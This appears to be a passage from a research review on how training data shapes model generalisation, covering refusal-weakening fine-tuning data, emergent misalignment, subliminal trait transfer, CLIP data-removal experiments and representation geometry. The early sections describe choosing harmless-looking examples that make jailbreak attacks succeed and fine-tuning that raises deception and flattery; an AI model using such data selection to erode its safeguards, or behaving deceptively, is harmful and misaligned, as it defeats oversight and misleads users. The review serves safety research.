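Gradient similarity has been more useful for finding ordinary-looking data that weaken a model's refusals. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients were close to those of harmful answers and far from those of safe ones. After a model was fine-tuned on these examples, over 70% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

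Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. They tested the models with an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request:

| Model | Attack success, all data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
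|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

A single small Qwen model that had not first been made harmful supplied the gradients for all three. The filter could therefore detect a general threat to refusals without the fine-tuned model that the test on insecure code seemed to require. More filtering did not always help, and removing 40% of the data brought the Llama model back to 39%. The removed examples more often contained arithmetic told as a story and failed attempts to run code, but Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the damage.

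### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Some apparent effects of training content may come from simpler features of the data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase. In the second, 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the third. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

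This affects how to interpret Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment. The examples may have worked because of their content, but showing this would require a comparison with answers of matched length. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, and they did reproduce emergent misalignment itself.

A single rate can also hide differences in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They divided the rise in each behaviour by the largest rise still possible, so an increase from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. They excluded test items about the subject of the training data and trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

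Rates on the standard eight questions tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but predicted poorly which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18.

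These profiles are hard to reconcile with a single switch from good to evil, although some of the differences come from comparing different base models. Susceptibility also varied widely, from an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model shifted so little because their fine-tuning method could not reach much of its unusual architecture. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

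Domingues and colleagues also point out that the competing explanations are based on different models, datasets and training methods. Until researchers test them under the same conditions, a prediction may fail because of the set-up rather than because the explanation is wrong.

### Traits passed on through number lists

In emergent misalignment, a person can see what insecure code and harmful advice have in common, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data has no visible connection to the behaviour it changes. In one experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing any answers with a visible connection to owls, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although it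 had never been instructed to love them.

The teacher and student have to start from the same weights, or very similar ones. The one-step formula suggests why, at least for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Suppose a small step has moved the teacher's weights by c times the gradient of its "owl" answer. This changes its output for a number prompt by cK, where K is the kernel between the owl question and the number prompt. A student with the same initial weights then takes a step towards the teacher's new output, with learning rate ε. The student's owl answer changes by

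ε × K × cK = εcK²

The result is positive even if K is negative. With K = −0.1 and both c and ε equal to 1, the teacher's number output falls by 0.1, and copying this fall raises the student's owl answer by 0.01. Each example changes the answer very little, but always in the same direction. A student with different initial weights has a different kernel K′, so its owl answer changes by εcKK′. If K′ is as likely to be negative as positive, these changes tend to cancel.

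Emergent misalignment can occur without this kind of match. Zhang and colleagues found it after training on chemistry answers from a public forum, and the most downvoted answers caused more of it than the most upvoted ones. People wrote those answers, so hidden traces of a teacher model cannot explain the result.

A student can pick up a different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's preference for all 30 changed, using the average change in each answer's log probability. Transfer was stronger within groups of similar traits, such as shades of red, in all 30 conditions. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. When the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion, the student's gain was 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet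 and only 0.16 for vermilion.

Early in training, nearly every colour teacher made most colours more likely and blue, the colour the model usually chose, less likely. Differences between teachers appeared later. This resembles how deep linear networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, but Zhao and Zhong did not test whether the cause is the same.

Researchers disagree about how the numbers carry a trait. Zur and colleagues proposed that the output layer has too few dimensions to represent all tokens independently, so certain tokens become entangled, and making *owl* more likely also makes a number such as *087* more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer does not require this bottleneck, and that a small share of the tokens in the data provides most of the signal. Zhao and Zhong's results also count against entangled tokens as the main explanation, since their three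 measures based on such tokens had correlations between −0.13 and 0.44 with the transfer matrix.

A measure of hidden activity did better. Zhao and Zhong recorded how the instruction to love a colour changed the teacher's activity just before it produced numbers. They added a fraction of this change to the untrained student's activity and asked for its favourite colour. The resulting preferences correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 with those that students acquired through training.

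*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) proposes that the weights connect a trait to its numbers by accident. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, noise should have weakened the transfer, but it became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports their view, though they acknowledge it does not prove that accidental connections carry the trait in a model without added noise.

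Hadley and Gultepe also expect that similar traits, such as loving lions and loving tigers, need not produce similar numbers. This conflicts with Zhao and Zhong's finding that the more alike two teachers' shifts in number probabilities were, the more their traits tended to transfer, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. The two views may be partly compatible. Similar instructions probably produce similar hidden activity, and any smooth mapping from that activity to numbers, even an arbitrary one, would turn similar activity into similar numbers. The numbers would then still reflect which traits are alike, even though they have no meaning of their own.

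## Tests of whether similarity causes generalisation

Much of the evidence from fine-tuned language models is correlational. Fine-tuning changes a model's answer more when the question is more similar to the training data. Such a correlation can appear even if similarity has no effect, because test items that resemble the training data may also be easier or show more common things.

Suppose a test set has 100 drawings of common objects and 100 of rare ones. Of these, 80 common and 20 rare drawings have a close match in the training data. A network recognises 70% of the common objects and 30% of the rare ones, whether or not they have a match. Its accuracy is then 62% on the drawings with a match and 38% on the others, even though the matches have no effect on its accuracy.

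An experimenter can test whether similarity causes generalisation by changing the data, for example by deleting the training examples that closely match the test examples and retraining the network. Minegishi and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they filtered fine-tuning data by its closeness to toxic features. It is easier to measure how similar the representations are and check whether this predicts the network's behaviour. But that shows only a correlation unless the experimenter also alters the representations, as Ramasesh and colleagues did when they rotated one task's features away from another's.

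### Removing the closest training images

OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, learned to match images from the web with their captions. It classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a dog". Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on sketches of the same kinds of objects, but CLIP does well, possibly because its training data contain many sketches very similar to those in the test.

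Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their representations in an already trained CLIP model. The raw correlation between similarity and accuracy was strong. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data.

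For the experiment, they used ImageNet as a yardstick. They found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, then deleted every web image that was more similar still. The remaining web images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. The full dataset had 201 million images (LAION without its duplicates, plus ImageNet's training set), and they trained a new CLIP model from scratch on each reduced version:

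| Test set | Images removed for this test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removal for all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val (ordinary photographs) | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network got wrong) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
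| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and views) | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |

The last column shows the effect of removing 12.4 million images, which made the data no closer than ImageNet to any of the six test sets. Accuracy fell clearly only on sketches and renditions, where millions of close matches had been removed. Even there, CLIP kept most of its advantage. Judging by its accuracy on ordinary photographs, a network trained on ImageNet would score only about 14% on the sketches, so the close matches explain about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity contributes to CLIP's performance but is not its main source, and suggested that the main source is the scale and diversity of the data.

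### Removing a whole style

A year later, largely the same group reached a less favourable conclusion about CLIP. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed every image they could identify as a rendition, regardless of its subject. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether an image kept its fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With strict settings, the classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

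They then trained CLIP models on datasets of the same size, 57 million images, with and without renditions. The accuracies are averages over several test sets, from which they had also removed images of the wrong style:

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
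| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing under a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. This is strong causal evidence, because the amount of data and the training method stayed the same. There is some generalisation across styles, since an accuracy of 17.81% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Natural images also make renditions more useful, since a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

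The two studies are consistent because they left different images in the training data. The 2023 experiment fixed the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, but left other pictures in the same style. For example, it might have removed the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog but kept thousands of sketches of cats, chairs and less similar dogs. After the removals for all six tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining web images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before. The 2024 experiment removed these other renditions as well.

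Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs training examples in the style of a test image, but not near-copies of the image. It may recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it has learned about sketches and about dogs, a possibility that Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised in 2023. Neither experiment tests this directly, because the renditions added in 2024 could show the same objects as the test images. A direct test would remove all sketches of dogs from the training data but keep photographs of dogs and sketches of everything else.

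Both studies trained only one small version of CLIP. In the second, leaving out renditions did about as much harm with a dataset of 4 million images as with one of 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the harm to persist in larger datasets. They also cite earlier evidence that the training data affect CLIP's robustness much more than its design does.

### Equally useful features, unequally represented

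Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often look for similarity in the representations instead. However, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that features a network uses equally well can take up very different shares of its representation. They trained networks to give two answers about a list of 32 values, each 0 or 1. The easy answer was one of the values, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks gave both answers perfectly on new examples.

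Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%. The network used both parts of the representation. Shifting the hidden activity along one feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature, and affected its answer for the other only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature's answer took a much smaller shift than reversing the easy one's.

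A simplified version shows how the overall cosine can mislead. One hidden coordinate is 3 or −3 for the easy feature, and a second is 1 or −1 for the hard feature. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 but get opposite hard answers, while (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have a cosine of −0.8 but get the same hard answer. The output weights for the hard answer use only the second coordinate, so the overall cosine does not show whether two inputs share that answer. The cosine can still predict how a new fact will spread, because new output weights would use both coordinates.

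Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the representation. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, earlier answers tended to take up more. But the bias does not always favour easy features. ResNets that had to name the colour, texture and shape of an object represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. In a task with several objects and only two categories per property, colour and texture were represented more strongly than shape.

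Hard features also allow more than one solution. For XOR, one network might compute "at least one" and "both" in its hidden layer and subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "only the first" and "only the second" and add them:

| Input | Hidden activity, first solution | Hidden activity, second solution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
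| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first solution represents the two inputs with output 1 identically, and the second does the same for the two inputs with output 0. The networks therefore produce the same outputs but differ in which inputs they represent as alike. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern in its four inputs, to include all such solutions, the gap between the easy and hard features disappeared.

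These biases affect representational similarity analysis, a common method for comparing networks with each other or with brains. Researchers measure how similarly each system represents every pair of inputs, then check how well the two sets of similarities agree. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task was very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. High agreement between two systems may therefore mean only that both represent the same simple features, and low agreement doesn't show that they compute different things.

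### Feature learning without generalisation

Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour, and Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that the amount by which training changes a representation is not a better sign of generalisation. They distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the representation changes) from its quality (how much the change helps). They measure quality by subtracting the trained network's error from the error of kernel regression with the network's neural tangent kernel.

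The features a network learns can be very useful. On functions that build up in steps, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, trained networks had errors orders of magnitude below those of the kernel once they had more than about 1,000 examples. To test whether measures of the strength of feature learning detect this usefulness, Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on correct answers with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled answers contain nothing that could help with new inputs, so a measure that tracks useful features should differ between the two cases.

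Their first measure, the change in the neural tangent kernel during training, did not separate correct from shuffled labels for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did separate them on the stepwise functions, with about 3,000 examples or more, but the difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which hardly changed the error on new inputs. Their second measure, the number of patterns in the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the output, did not separate correct from shuffled labels on either kind of data.

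A measure of superposition did somewhat better. With 20,000 correct examples, the first layer represented a few features with nearly one dimension each and did not represent most of the others. This did not happen when the answers were shuffled. The pattern did not hold in deeper layers, even though the test loss was 0.0000002 for correct answers and 6.4 for shuffled ones.

The results with shuffled labels show that a network's representation can change a great deal without the network learning anything useful. They do not show whether stronger feature learning tends to help when the labels are correct. A network can also generalise well with little change to its representation if its initial kernel already suits the task, as in some of the fine-tuning that Malladi and colleagues studied.

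Agreement between separately trained networks is no safer as a sign of quality. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of linear networks with one hidden layer, each trained on its own noisy examples from the same teacher. From small starting weights, each hidden layer represents a single direction. With ν training examples per input coordinate and a signal-to-noise ratio s, the correlation between the two networks' directions is

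ρ = s / (s + 1/(ν − 1)) if ν is above 1, and ρ = νs / (s + 1/(1 − ν)) if ν is below 1

If s is 1, this formula and the standard one for the error of such networks give the following values. The error is relative to the teacher's noise-free answers, and a network that always answers 0 has an error of 1:

| Examples per coordinate (ν) | Correlation between networks | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
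| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 9.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

As ν increases from 0.1 to 0.5, the networks become more alike, but their error rises. They have almost the same error at ν = 0.1 and ν = 2, but the correlation is ten times higher at ν = 2. Umar and Laio also found that more agreement did not always mean better generalisation in simulations of nonlinear networks, including some trained on real data.

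### Predicting failure from geometry

A more specific measure of a representation's shape might predict generalisation better than the amount of change or agreement does. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that need only familiar data to predict how well a network's features will work for new classes.

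They treat the representations of all images of one class as a cloud of points. Its effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating classes. Its effective radius R is the size of that spread. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low if training has compressed the clouds wastefully. The three determine how many random dimensions a linear classifier needs, on average, to separate P classes:

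N = P × D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²))

With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the classifier needs about 11 dimensions. If D falls to 5, it needs fewer than 6. A low D makes the *familiar* classes easier to separate, so it is not obviously a bad sign.

Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decay and random starts. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88 and 95%. The researchers then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. In their conference poster, Chou and colleagues give these correlations with accuracy on the new classes:

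| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy as predictor | Effective dimension as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Networks with a higher dimension did better on new classes. This fits the theory of transfer, in which training on a source task stretches some directions relative to others. A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2 for two independent coordinates that each have variance 1, but only 1.22 if training stretches one of them threefold. In the earlier example, the same stretching helped one target task greatly and hurt another. A low dimension may therefore be a sign that features are narrow, but it cannot show which new tasks the network will do worse on.

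A harder test used 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with older weights and with newer weights that are more accurate on ImageNet. For each architecture, Chou and colleagues predicted that the version with higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other image datasets, and made no prediction if the two measures disagreed. They report that 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct, compared with 37% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy.

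That comparison overstates how informative the geometry is. The 126 predictions cover 14 architectures, while the 37% appears to cover all 20. On the same 14, choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy is right about a third of the time. But always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. The geometric measures gave the same choice as this rule for every architecture except WideResNet, so their whole advantage over it comes from that one architecture, where they pointed to the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets. They also did poorly on the two largest vision transformers, with one and four correct predictions out of nine.

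Ordinary test accuracy predicted failure better than any of the measures when the test images showed familiar classes with added noise, blur or changed brightness. Distances between datasets also failed to predict transfer with frozen features in Tahir and colleagues' model.

These results also don't show that a low dimension causes failure. Chou and colleagues varied the training settings, which may have affected the dimension and the accuracy on new classes separately. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) claims a causal link, but to accuracy in general rather than to failure on unfamiliar data. Across 52 ImageNet models, the participation ratio of the last layer correlated with accuracy at up to 0.75 after adjusting for model size. Yadav then found that adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy, and that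 removing the directions with the least variance hardly affected it.

Neither intervention changes only the geometry. Noise also destroys information, and equal noise in every direction would raise the participation ratio. For example, adding noise of variance 10 to each of two coordinates with variances 9 and 1 raises the ratio from 1.22 to 1.87. Removing weak directions lowers the ratio only slightly, so stable accuracy is, if anything, weak evidence against a causal role.

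*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) altered the training images by adding noise or cutting out patches in varying amounts. The representations changed shape in an orderly way as the alterations grew stronger. These differences in shape predicted which networks would gain most from combining their answers, but the study did not test whether the differences also predict failure on unfamiliar data. A more direct experiment would add a penalty during training that keeps the effective dimension high, then test the network on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest this kind of intervention for future work.
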